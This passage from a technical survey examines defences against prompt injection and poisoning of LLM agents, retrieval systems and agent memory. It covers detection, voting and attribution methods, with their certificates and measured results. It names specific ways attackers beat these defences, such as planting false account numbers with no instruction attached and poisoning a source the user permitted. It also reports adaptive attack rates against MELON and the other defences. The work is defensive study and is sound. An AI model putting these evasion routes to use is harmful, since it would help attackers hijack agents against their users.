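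An automated attacker that knew the defence succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. Every successful attack made the agent visit a particular website. Such a visit could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task, so the attacker needed only a mild hint, not a command. The defence failed in these cases because it was unclear what the user's request permitted.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request and keeps the outside text. The researchers reasoned that a hijacked agent acts on the planted instruction whatever the user asked for. The program replaces the request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. It then compares the resulting tool calls with those the agent proposes for the real request, and raises an alarm if they are similar. MELON flags agreement between runs, whereas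 the subset test flags disagreement, because the two methods remove different parts of the input.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also raised false alarms on nine clean tasks, a rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues think these alarms warn of a real risk, because anyone who can edit the list can direct the agent. But the user authorized the agent to follow the list, so an alarm based on influence alone overrides the user's decision.

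MELON's results were less consistent in later tests. When He and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the average attack success rate only from 15.5% to 10.5%. Zhu and colleagues had reported a cut from 28.5% to 1.3% on the same model, with a somewhat different set of attacks. The automated attacker that rarely beat AttriGuard on Gemini succeeded against MELON in 82% of the same 61 cases.

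| Method | What the extra runs change | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Subset test | Random segments are missing | The outputs differ |
| CausalArmor | The request or one segment is missing | A segment matters more than the request |
| AttriGuard | Outside text has lost its commands | The proposed call disappears |
| MELON | The request is missing | The proposed call remains |

AttriGuard and MELON can let legitimate lookups through because they check for instructions to the agent, and an account number isn't one. This probably also makes them weak against corpus poisoning. If an attacker plants a false account number for Alice without any instruction, AttriGuard's rewriting should preserve it. MELON's neutral request gives the agent no reason to make a payment, so no calls match. CausalArmor may well flag the segment, but its rewriting model is instructed to keep relevant facts. A subset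 test would react the same way to the false number as to the genuine one.

### An audit with authorization held fixed

Most evaluations compare attacked tasks with clean ones. The two differ in the outside text, the action and whether the user authorized it, so a higher score under attack could reflect any of these differences. To separate them, Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Within each case, they kept the user's permission, the action and its intended effect the same, and changed only whether one required value, such as an account number, came from the user or from a legitimate tool.

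Each case's score was its CausalArmor signal, which is the support an action gets from the request minus the support it gets from outside text. A case with a lower score looks more like an attack. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each served as the scoring model.

Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases under both scorers. The average score fell by 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Support from the request fell and support from the tool result rose in every case. The moved value accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma, so the signal was measuring influence correctly. With the threshold at zero, CausalArmor's default, this harmless change switched the decision from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and never from "flag" to "allow".

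Ahad and colleagues then compared each authorized action with an unauthorized one of the same kind, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorized actions scored worse on average, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the signal does contain information about attacks. But removing authorization shifted the score less on average than the harmless move did. The harmless move caused the larger shift in 23 of 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

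No threshold cleanly separated authorized from unauthorized actions. Thresholds that flagged none of the authorized actions caught only 25.0% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. A threshold of zero caught 75.0% with Llama and 91.7% with Gemma, but also flagged 62.5% and 72.9% of the authorized actions. Those false alarm rates do not predict the rates in ordinary use, because Ahad and colleagues chose cases in which a required value could come from a tool.

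Lookups of this kind occur in ordinary benchmark tasks. In 25 clean tasks containing 29 sensitive actions, the user's request outweighed the outside text in 75.0% of actions where the user had supplied the needed value, and in 16.7% of actions where the agent had to find it. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 16 to 94 percentage points.

Ahad and colleagues tested a reconstruction of CausalArmor's signal, which they built from the published formula because the code was not available. When they ran the reconstruction as a full defence on 949 attacked tasks, 3.4% of the attacks succeeded, which is somewhat worse than the published results. A high score also has mild consequences in the real system, because it triggers rewriting rather than a block. In a separate check, the reconstruction rewrote text in 18 of 26 clean decisions, which took about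 2.4 seconds each time, but Ahad and colleagues did not show that this made any task fail.

Leave-one-out scores are also only indirect evidence about random subsets, because they measure how the probability of one fixed action changes when one segment is missing, while the subset test removes many segments and compares new outputs. But the subset test reacts to a missing account number for the same reason, and the calculation for Alice's payment gave the same ordering. The attack scored highest, but the harmless move caused the larger change.

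### From scores to outcomes

A guardrail built on a poor score can still work well, because later steps can correct the score's errors. Ahad and colleagues therefore tested two working systems on the matched cases. AgentWatcher, which uses a model to judge the most influential text against written rules, did well when the outside text agreed with the user's request, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and four of 24 authorized ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind. Those flags correctly indicated a conflict in the context, but they did not depend on whether the agent had followed the outside text.

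AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, over 240 trials of each. The difference could be due to chance. The judging model blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions it received and 66% of the authorized ones. But more than half of the unauthorized actions never reached it, because the second run had produced exactly the same call and the program let them through. The subset test has the same weakness under saturation, because a comparison cannot reveal an attack that affects both sides.

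AttriGuard performed much better in complete runs. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 ordinary tasks from start to finish, five times under each condition. When outside text conflicted with the request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. They had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorized outcomes more under conflict than when the text agreed with the request, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction. Under conflict, authorized outcomes rose from 54.3% to 67.1% of runs, although the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

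The agent's behaviour after a block explains much of this. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action under conflict, the agent went on to complete the authorized one. In all nine runs where it wrongly blocked an authorized action, the user lost the intended outcome. The conflicting text was the same instruction in every run and was not designed to evade the defence, so the 2.9% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against adaptive attackers.

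### Checking what the user permitted

Defenders of these methods can accept the audit and still argue that dependence is useful evidence if another check establishes what the user permitted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports combining the two. It argues that filtering malicious text treats only the symptom unless the system also limits the agent's authority, and that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause unless it also tracks untrusted influence.

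Several systems apply this idea to individual arguments of a tool call. The system in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) lets a web page supply the body of an email but requires the recipient to come from the user's request. *ROPE* (2026) describes a fixed list of sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, with a rule for each task about where their values may come from.

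*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which works out these rules from the user's request and the list of tools before reading any outside text. When a user asks for a flight and a hotel, for example, the flight code must come from the flight search, and a code from a hotel listing is rejected. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1% while the agent completed 76% of its tasks. Such a rule would accept Alice's number from the bank's records and reject one from an unrelated email, although both influence the payment equally.

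Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested two kinds of check, separately and together, on 200 constructed attacks. 50.5% of the attacks succeeded when the program checked only whether each value came from a trusted source, and 37.0% succeeded when it checked only whether the user had authorized the value. Using both checks reduced this to 24.0%, and adding rules for database queries and web addresses reduced it to 12.0%. All the remaining successful attacks changed content, such as the subject of an email, and none changed the recipient.

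In another 50 attacks, the wrong value came from a trusted internal document. For instance, the agent took the legal team's address from the company directory when the user had asked it to write to a manager. The source check let all 50 through, but the full system stopped them. These results support the defenders' reply, but they also suggest that most of the protection comes from the permission check. The test also favoured that check, because Ameur and colleagues gave the program a correct list of what the user had authorized.

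A request often leaves out the value that the program needs to check. A user who says "pay Alice" has authorized a payment to a person, and the program has to match that person to a number. Ameur and colleagues did this with a directory they had compiled by hand. A stricter check that accepted only values written in the request rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because those requests referred to a person or a web address indirectly.

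None of these experiments combined a permission check with subset disagreement. In principle, the subset test could show that a payment depends on one email and that the account number is the part that changes. The program could then apply its rule about where account numbers may come from, but a rule that forbids taking them from emails would have stopped the payment without the subset test. The test therefore helps mainly when the rule allows the source, for example when the user has told the agent to use the payment details in the supplier's emails. A planted email that appears to come from the supplier then passes the permission check, and the subset test cannot distinguish it from a genuine one. But because the test can show that one email determines where the money goes, the program can ask for confirmation from a second source or from the user.

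Other defences leave much the same case unsolved. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that poison the permitted source, and He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text decide the whole action. Permission checks help even less when the user only asks a question. Someone who asks who won a contest has implicitly allowed any relevant document to influence the answer, including one that an attacker wrote.

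## Answering by vote over subsets

Where a permission check cannot help, a vote over subsets can still limit how much each document changes the answer. The program runs the model on different parts of the context, as the subset test does, but returns the answer that most runs support. Several voting systems come with a certificate, a proved bound on what any attacker within stated limits can achieve. These certificates apply to the final answer, so they are indirect evidence about the alarm.

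### Recovery and detection certificates

A recovery certificate guarantees that the system still gives the normal answer whatever an attacker within the budget writes, while a detection certificate guarantees only that the system either gives the normal answer or raises an alarm.

For recovery, most of the subsets have to survive the attack. Suppose that a share $s$ of all possible subsets gives the normal answer when the context is clean, and that the attacker then rewrites $r$ segments. A subset that contains none of those segments is the same as before, so a model that always gives the same output for the same input will give the same answer. Only the tainted subsets can change, and they make up a share $1-p$ of the total, where $p$ is the chance of drawing a clean subset. The normal answer therefore keeps at least $s-(1-p)$ of the subsets, and it is sure to keep its majority if

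$$s + p > \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

With 20 emails and subsets of five, $p$ is 0.75 if the attacker rewrites one email, so more than 75% of the subsets must have given the normal answer before the attack. With two rewritten emails, $p$ is 0.55 and the requirement rises to 95%. With three, $p$ is 0.40, and even unanimous agreement before the attack is not enough. An alarm would still have a good chance of working with three rewritten emails, because the one-sided guarantee requires only one clean draw, and five draws include at least one 92% of the time.

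Detection certificates are easier to obtain, but they are of little use without a measured false alarm rate, because a program that raised an alarm on every context would satisfy one.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify an alarm directly. Their filter checks whether a text and an image are unsafe together. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the pair and flags the pair if the share classified as unsafe exceeds a threshold. The proof bounds how far an attacker can lower that share by changing a limited number of words and slightly altering the image. The threshold can be far below one half because flagging does not require a majority.

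They also tried a method that keeps random parts of the text and the image. On memes whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together, this method certified no cases, however much it kept. Random removal breaks up the combination that makes the meme harmful, just as small subsets rarely contain all the parts of a three-part attack.

### Masked images

The recovery argument comes from image recognition. In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced randomized ablation, which classifies many copies of an image, each keeping only a few random pixels, and returns the most common label. Sharma based the vote over an agent's memory on this method and on a later version by Zeng and colleagues, which masks random words in a text.

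Other image defences used disagreement among predictions on masked copies of an image. Minority Reports, also from 2020, slides a mask across an image and classifies each masked version. If an attacker has altered one small patch, the classifier returns the original label for the few versions where the mask covers the patch and the attacker's label for the rest. The defence treats such a minority of differing labels as a sign of attack, so its certificate is for detecting attacks.

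PatchCleanser, from 2022, uses the same disagreement to recover the label. If all the masked versions get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it adds a second mask, in every possible position, to each version whose label differs from the majority. If one of these versions keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

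This works because the classifier labels a version correctly wherever the second mask goes if the first mask hides the patch. A version with a wrong label still shows some of the patch, and its label changes when the second mask covers the patch. The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A language model would have to answer correctly with any two parts of the context missing, which may be impossible if only one or two parts state the necessary fact.

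### Disjoint groups

Chong Xiang, who led the work on PatchCleanser, later worked on RobustRAG, a similar defence for retrieved documents (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*). RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups that do not overlap. The model answers from each group separately, so a planted passage can affect only the answer from its own group. The program then combines the answers.

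For multiple-choice questions, a plain vote is enough. Suppose the model answers separately from each of nine unmanipulated passages, and it answers A six times, B twice and "I don't know" once. A leads B by four votes. An attacker who adds one passage can give B only one more vote, so A still wins whatever that passage contains.

Free-form answers are harder to count because the model can word the same answer in many ways. RobustRAG has two methods for combining them.

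**Keyword aggregation** extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The program discards rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining ones, without the passages. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, and one passage is malicious. The attacker can then influence only the keywords that exactly one honest answer contains. Keywords in two or more honest answers always stay, and keywords in none are always discarded, so the attacker's false claim drops out unless an honest answer happens to use the same words. To certify a question, the program runs the model on every combination of the keywords the attacker can influence and records the worst answer. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, the program does not certify the question.

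**Decoding aggregation** combines the runs one token at a time. For each group, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across groups. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one malicious group can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the program uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model predicts without any documents, which the attacker cannot affect through the passages. This method suits longer texts, where keywords would lose too much information.

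On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could certify 38% of the questions, meaning that no attack within the budget can produce a wrong answer to them, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. For the other 33% that RobustRAG answered correctly, the proof could not rule out a successful attack, though none may exist. In tests with actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the evaluation assumed one malicious passage among ten.

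Larger groups give the model more material for each answer but leave fewer groups to outvote those containing planted passages. If all the passages go into one group, RobustRAG becomes an ordinary system whose answer a single planted passage can control.

Disjoint groups would also help an alarm. If 20 emails are split into four groups of five, an attacker with three emails can taint at most three groups, so at least one is clean. Four random subsets of five emails include a clean one only 87% of the time. Disjoint groups therefore ensure that the third condition of the one-sided guarantee holds, provided the attacker controls fewer segments than there are groups. If the attacker plants four emails, one in each group, the guarantee is lost because no group is clean, whereas random subsets might still include a clean one.

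### The largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* uses the model's answers to decide which documents to trust. The model answers from each document separately, and a language-inference model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The model writes the final answer from that set.

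If the contradiction check never errs, the honest documents have no lines between them, because they all agree. A malicious document contradicts every honest one, so any set with no lines that includes it can contain only malicious documents. As long as fewer than half the documents are malicious, the largest set with no lines is exactly the set of honest documents.

The main theorem allows for errors. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, and it limits two error rates. Let $h$ be the number of honest documents. The check may find a false contradiction between two honest answers with probability less than $\mu/h$, where $\mu$ is a constant below one half. It may miss a contradiction between an honest and a malicious answer with probability less than

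$$\frac{(1-\mu)h-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,h},$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive constant and $e \approx 2.718$. Under these assumptions, the chance that the chosen set includes a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With 100 documents, 20 of them malicious, and $\mu = 1/4$, the two limits allow the check to miss about 27% of the real contradictions but to invent one in only 0.3% of honest pairs. Doubling the number of documents halves the 0.3%. The language-inference model in the experiments scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores do not measure either error rate directly, but they suggest that 0.3% would be hard to reach.

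The proof also assumes that the errors are independent, but an attacker who found wording that hid one contradiction would probably be able to hide many others with the same wording. Planted text that only removes something from the answer, such as a deadline, may not contradict anything.

Simulations with fewer documents are more encouraging. With a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones, malicious documents almost never entered the largest set until they made up about 3 of 10 documents or 7 of 20. Errors were independent in these simulations too.

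In tests with GPT-4o-mini on ten documents, the consistent-set method's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 76% without an attack and 70% when a prompt injection replaced the top-ranked document. Accuracy fell from 77% to 49% for an undefended system and from 71% to 68% for RobustRAG's keyword method. The two defences differed more on biographies, which a judging model scored out of 100. Without an attack, the consistent-set method scored 80, while RobustRAG scored 61 because a few keywords are a poor basis for a long text.

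**Weighted sampling** extends the method to larger collections, for which finding the largest set would take too long. In the experiments, the program drew 20 subsets of two documents from a collection of 50, had the model answer from each subset, and looked for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. Each document had 90% of the weight of the one ranked just above it.

With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on RealtimeQA was 77% without an attack, 69% with the top-ranked document replaced, and 77% with the bottom-ranked one replaced. The method mostly avoided the bottom document rather than detecting it, because the document had so little weight that it entered any of the 20 subsets for only about 2% of questions. In another test, performance held up well even when the attacker controlled 40% of the documents, but these were always the lowest-ranked ones. With the same weights, the bottom 20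 of 50 documents together account for less than 4% of draws. Replacing the top-ranked document is a better test of detection because it taints about four of the 20 subsets on average, and it lowered accuracy by eight points.

The certificate for sampling is weaker than its worked example suggests. In that example, malicious documents hold a tenth of the weight, so 81% of subsets of two are clean, and 20 draws are enough for a guarantee of almost 98%. The example assumes that the method for combining the answers tolerates half of the subsets being tainted, which requires a perfect contradiction check. The theorem for an imperfect check allows only a fifth to be tainted. The expected share of tainted subsets, 19%, is so close to that limit that the same formula would require about 19,000 draws for the same guarantee.

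### The most central subset

Tan and colleagues' system, PRA-RAG, compares subsets before the model answers. It forms subsets of the retrieved passages, represents each subset by joining its passages' embeddings, and measures the angle between every pair of subsets. For each subset, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of the subsets lie, and it picks the subset for which that angle is smallest. The model answers from an average of the chosen passages' embeddings, weighted by each passage's similarity to the question. Because the model generates only one answer, PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question in their tests, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

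The certificate requires clean subsets to be a majority:

$$\binom{n-r}{m} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{m}.$$

With eight passages and subsets of three, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, so the condition holds. It fails with two planted passages, as the earlier calculation showed. The main experiments used one planted passage in eight. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the defense cut the attack success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. Without an attack, accuracy was 60%, compared with 61% for the undefended system.

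Tan and colleagues state in their threat model that robustness needs only this majority, not geometric separation between clean and poisoned passages. In an appendix, however, they also assume that most clean subsets lie within some distance of a single point in the embedding space, and that every tainted subset lies beyond that distance by a positive margin. They acknowledge that without such a margin, no geometric method can guarantee choosing a clean subset.

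This assumption is demanding because a tainted subset of three may share two passages with a clean one, so the planted passage has to be unusual enough to move the subset's embedding away from those of clean subsets. An email that copies a genuine invoice and changes only the account number would barely move the embedding. The most central subset can therefore be tainted even when the majority condition holds and most subsets are clean.

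Even where the certificate holds, it applies only to the context, not the answer. It bounds the angle by which an attack can shift the chosen embedding. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average bound under one attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Embeddings 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so a bound of 70 degrees allows a large change in meaning. For another model, some average bounds exceeded 90 degrees.

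The system also worked where its certificate does not apply. With four planted passages among 20, 49% of subsets of three and 28% of subsets of five are clean, both short of a majority. Attacks still succeeded only 0% to 3% of the time, probably because the planted passages were easy to tell apart by their embeddings. A plot of the subsets shows the tainted ones in a different region. Planted passages made to resemble the others would be a harder test.

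The average bound for clean contexts was 0.79 radians, well below 1.23, but this gap alone doesn't show that the bound would work as an alarm, because some of it comes from the formula. When the formula is set for one planted passage among eight, it uses the distance to the 49th-nearest subset instead of the 28th, so the bound would rise even if the context were unchanged.

### A vote over an agent's memory

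Sharma's system takes its vote over labels (correct, malicious or neither), with five runs of five memory entries each. In the worst case, every run that includes a planted entry gives the malicious answer. For that answer to win a majority, more than half of the $T$ runs must be tainted. The program draws the subsets independently, so the number of tainted runs has a binomial distribution, and for an odd number of runs the chance of a malicious majority is at most

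$$\sum_{i=(T+1)/2}^{T} \binom{T}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{\,T-i}.$$

With one planted entry among 20, a subset of five leaves it out with probability $p = 15/20 = 0.75$. The chances that exactly three, four and five of five runs include the planted entry are 0.0879, 0.0146 and 0.0010, totaling 0.1035, or 10.4%. Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials, below this bound, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8% to 10.9%. A second Claude model gave the same rate.

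The table adds results for smaller stores, which had ten legitimate entries. The last column shows how often at least one of the five subsets is clean, which is the minimum required for an alarm.

| Entries in store | Planted entries | Bound on the vote | Malicious answer won: direct copies | Malicious answer won: paraphrases | At least one clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested | 99.9% |
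| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% | 98% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 85% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 66% |

To keep the bound near 10%, an operator needs about 19 entries in the pool for each planted one, or 57 for three. Sharma suggests limiting how many entries each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, so that an attacker cannot plant many.

More runs help the vote only when most subsets are clean. When one of 20 entries is planted, going from five runs to 11 lowers the bound from 10.4% to 3.4%. When three of 13 are planted, the same increase raises the bound from 94.5% to about 99%, because most subsets are tainted and the vote reflects that majority more reliably. In the second case, the extra runs also raise the chance of at least one clean subset from 66% to 91%, so they can improve an alarm even though they make the vote worse.

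The paraphrased attacks exceeded the bound by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Each excess is within sampling error, but the proof also assumes that the winner needs a majority, while the program returns the most common of the three labels. With five runs, two malicious answers can tie with two others, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. With seven, three malicious answers can win outright if the other four split evenly between "correct" and "neither". Strictly, the 7.1% bound that Sharma quotes for seven runs does not cover this case.

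The gap would be wider in a deployed system that grouped answers by meaning, because two matching false answers would outvote three clean answers that each meant something different.

The certificate bounds only how often the malicious answer wins, so it does not guarantee a correct answer. When "neither" wins, the vote protects the user from a false policy but leaves the question unanswered.

Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, but Sharma ran only 80 trials across four set-ups. If they were evenly divided, each set-up had 20 questions and the fall amounts to one question, so the true fall could be close to zero or considerably larger than five percentage points. The defence also uses ten model calls per question instead of one, because it generates five answers and judges each one.

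In a more realistic test, the attacker could only talk to the agent, which then wrote the false entry into its own memory. The entry reached the pool in all 150 trials. The agent gave the malicious answer in 65.3% of trials without the defence and 5.3% with it. The low rate is not entirely due to the defence, since the undefended agent already resisted the false claim in three of the 15 scenarios.

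### Changing the instructions instead

All of these methods protect the answer by making sure that the planted text is missing from some runs or from some of the material they compare. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the whole context in every run and varies the system prompt, which it picks at random from a set that encourages different ways of reasoning. It usually collects five responses. If the task has a fixed list of possible answers, it discards responses not on the list and takes the most common of the rest. For open-ended tasks, it groups the responses by meaning, and a judging model chooses the one that best fits the user's request.

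When a small Llama model answered by an ordinary vote over repeated runs, a strong hand-written attack got it to perform the injected task between 34% and 45% of the time across six sets of questions. Liu and colleagues explain that such a vote works when errors are independent, but an attack pushes all the runs towards the same wrong output. SecInfer cut the success rate to almost zero on the same attacks. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 21% to 2%, while task completion fell only from 40% to 39%.

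Most of the protection must come from the selection step, because SecInfer can choose the right response even when four of the five follow the attacker, whereas the vote would choose the attacker's response. Comparing those five responses would give $D = 0.4$, but five identical malicious responses would give $D = 0$. No subset is guaranteed to be clean, so a certificate cannot be derived from a counting argument.

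The selection step also works only if the attacker wants something visibly different from what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SecInfer is ineffective when the injected task has the same fixed list of possible answers as the user's task. Corpus poisoning is likely to cause the same problem in open-ended tasks. If a user asks for an account number and the planted text supplies a false one, the false response fits the request as well as the true one. Removing segments can expose the false number when untampered segments give a different one.

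### From a vote to an alarm

A vote can give a safe answer simply because none of the runs included the planted text. With one planted entry among 20, all five of Sharma's subsets exclude it 24% of the time. The vote is then safe, but comparing the five outputs shows no sign of manipulation. A voting system's low attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it detects attacks.

One of Sharma's comparisons comes closer to testing an alarm. Its baseline, modelled on a defence called A-MemGuard, has the model answer once with its memory and once without. If the two answers differ, the program uses the one without memory. This is the subset test reduced to a full-context run and an empty subset, which is always clean. The malicious answer got through in 3.8% of 450 trials, compared with 8.0% for the vote on the same store.

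Detection was easy in these scenarios because they concerned the policies of an invented company. The model could not know these policies, so its answer without memory almost always differed from the planted claim. For the same reason, that answer would differ from a genuine policy in memory, and the program would then discard a correct answer. Sharma compared the two defences only on attack success, so this baseline's false alarm rate is unknown.

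A clean subset must also contain enough evidence to answer the question. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue that voting over separate documents assumes that each relevant document can answer the question alone and that the search returns enough of them. They argue that these conditions rarely hold in practice and propose filtering documents during the search instead. Larger subsets relax the first condition but are less likely to be clean.

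A shortage of evidence can set off a false alarm without changing the result of a vote. If three of five clean runs give the right account number and two answer that they cannot tell, the vote still returns the right number, but the disagreement sets off the alarm. An experimenter would need the individual answers behind each vote to measure the false alarm rate.

All the certificates also depend on a limit on how much the attacker controls, whether that is one passage in ten, a fifth of the documents or one memory entry in about 19. An alarm needs a limit too, though it can be looser, and the program cannot infer that limit from outputs that agree.

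## Finding the segment behind a disagreement

When outputs from different subsets disagree, the same runs can help identify the segment responsible. The program records which segments were in each subset and estimates how much each segment changes the output, a task known as context attribution. A large effect is a reason to suspect a segment but does not prove an attack, since a segment with information the agent needs can also have a large effect.

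### Estimating effects from the runs

Suppose a context holds six emails and the program draws eight subsets of three. Every honest email contains the genuine account number, and the model outputs the false number whenever a subset includes a planted email. The table shows the outputs when only email 4 is planted, and when emails 4 and 5 are planted with the same false number.

| Run | Emails kept | Output if 4 is planted | Output if 4 and 5 are planted |
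|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | false | false |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | genuine | false |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | false | false |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | genuine | false |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5 | false | false |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6 | genuine | genuine |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5 | false | false |
| 8 | 1, 2, 6 | genuine | genuine |

The output to explain is the false number, because the model gives it when it has the full context and the agent would act on it. A simple estimate of an email's effect is the share of runs with the email that produce the false number, minus the share of runs without the email that do.

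| Email | Effect if 4 is planted | Effect if 4 and 5 are planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one planted email, all four runs that include email 4 give the false number and the other four do not, so its effect is 1. Each subset has only three places, so including an honest email leaves less room for the planted one. This lowers an honest email's expected score to −0.2, and the rest of the variation is chance, so the negative scores for emails 3 and 6 do not mean that they protect the model.

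Longer contexts need only a few more runs. Suppose the program includes each segment with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and one planted segment determines every output. The probability that a given harmless segment is present and absent in the same runs as the planted one is $2^{-T}$ over $T$ runs. With 100 segments and eight runs, an average of 0.4 harmless segments match the planted one, which is too many to identify it reliably. With 14 runs, the average falls to 0.006. Doubling the number of segments takes only one extra run to keep the average about the same, although more runs would be needed if the model sometimes ignores the planted text.

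### Two segments with the same false claim

When emails 4 and 5 are both planted, they mask each other, so every email has a leave-one-out score of 0. The random subsets still give both planted emails a positive score because runs 6 and 8 omit both.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) observed this failure with a real model. For each question, they planted five passages, each of which could usually produce the false answer alone, and retrieved 50 passages in total. Of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest, only 24% to 34% were planted, depending on the question set.

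The opposite approach is to give the model one segment at a time and check whether it still produces the output. This finds duplicates easily but misses segments that work only together. When an attack needed two planted instructions, this approach found 14% of the planted text, while TracLLM, a method described below, found 95%.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both situations. Imagine adding the segments to an empty context one at a time in random order. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of the output when that segment goes in:

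$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ segments, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the output when the model sees only the segments in $S$. Suppose the segments are added in random order. If either of two planted emails is enough to change the output, the one added first changes it. If both are necessary, the one added second changes it. Each email is equally likely to be added before the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases.

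The table compares the scores each planted segment receives in the ideal case. The last row uses the simple estimate from the previous example, but with each segment included independently half the time.

| Method | Two planted, either is enough | Five planted, any one is enough | Two planted, both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
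| Random halves | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

Random halves give a much weaker signal with five copies because only one subset in 32 omits them all. Shapley values average over subsets of every size, including small ones that are more likely to omit every copy. But computing them exactly requires trying every subset, and estimating them from even one random order of 50 segments takes about 50 model runs.

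### Attribution in long contexts

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects of all segments together with a regression. It includes each segment with probability 1/2 and measures how likely the language model still is to give its original response. After repeating this for many subsets, it fits a linear model that predicts the log probability of the response from the segments present. Each segment's weight is its score. The linear model is fitted with LASSO, a method that pushes most weights to zero, because a typical statement depends on only a few segments.

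This sparsity keeps the number of runs low. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 subsets for a context of 98 sentences. The number of subsets needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of segments and $k$ is the number that matter, much like the count of matching patterns above. In tests with prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

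It did less well in the TracLLM experiments, with five planted passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, only 74% of its top five passages were planted, even with 500 subsets per context. Repetition probably explains part of the drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear model to fail when many segments repeat the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are missing. They suggest holding out a few subsets and checking how well the linear model predicts them.

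Faster versions of leave-one-out do not solve the problem of repeated segments. *AttriBoT* (2024), for example, uses a smaller model to select the segments worth scoring, but even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out would give duplicate segments a score of zero.

TracLLM reduces the computation needed for Shapley values by scoring groups of segments. It keeps halving the context until there are more than $K$ groups, where $K$ is the number of segments it will eventually name. It scores each group, keeps the best $K$, halves those and repeats until every group is a single segment. For 200 segments and $K = 5$, this takes about 60 group scores instead of 200 individual ones. Wang and colleagues also combine the Shapley scores with leave-one-out and single-segment scores by taking the highest of the three.

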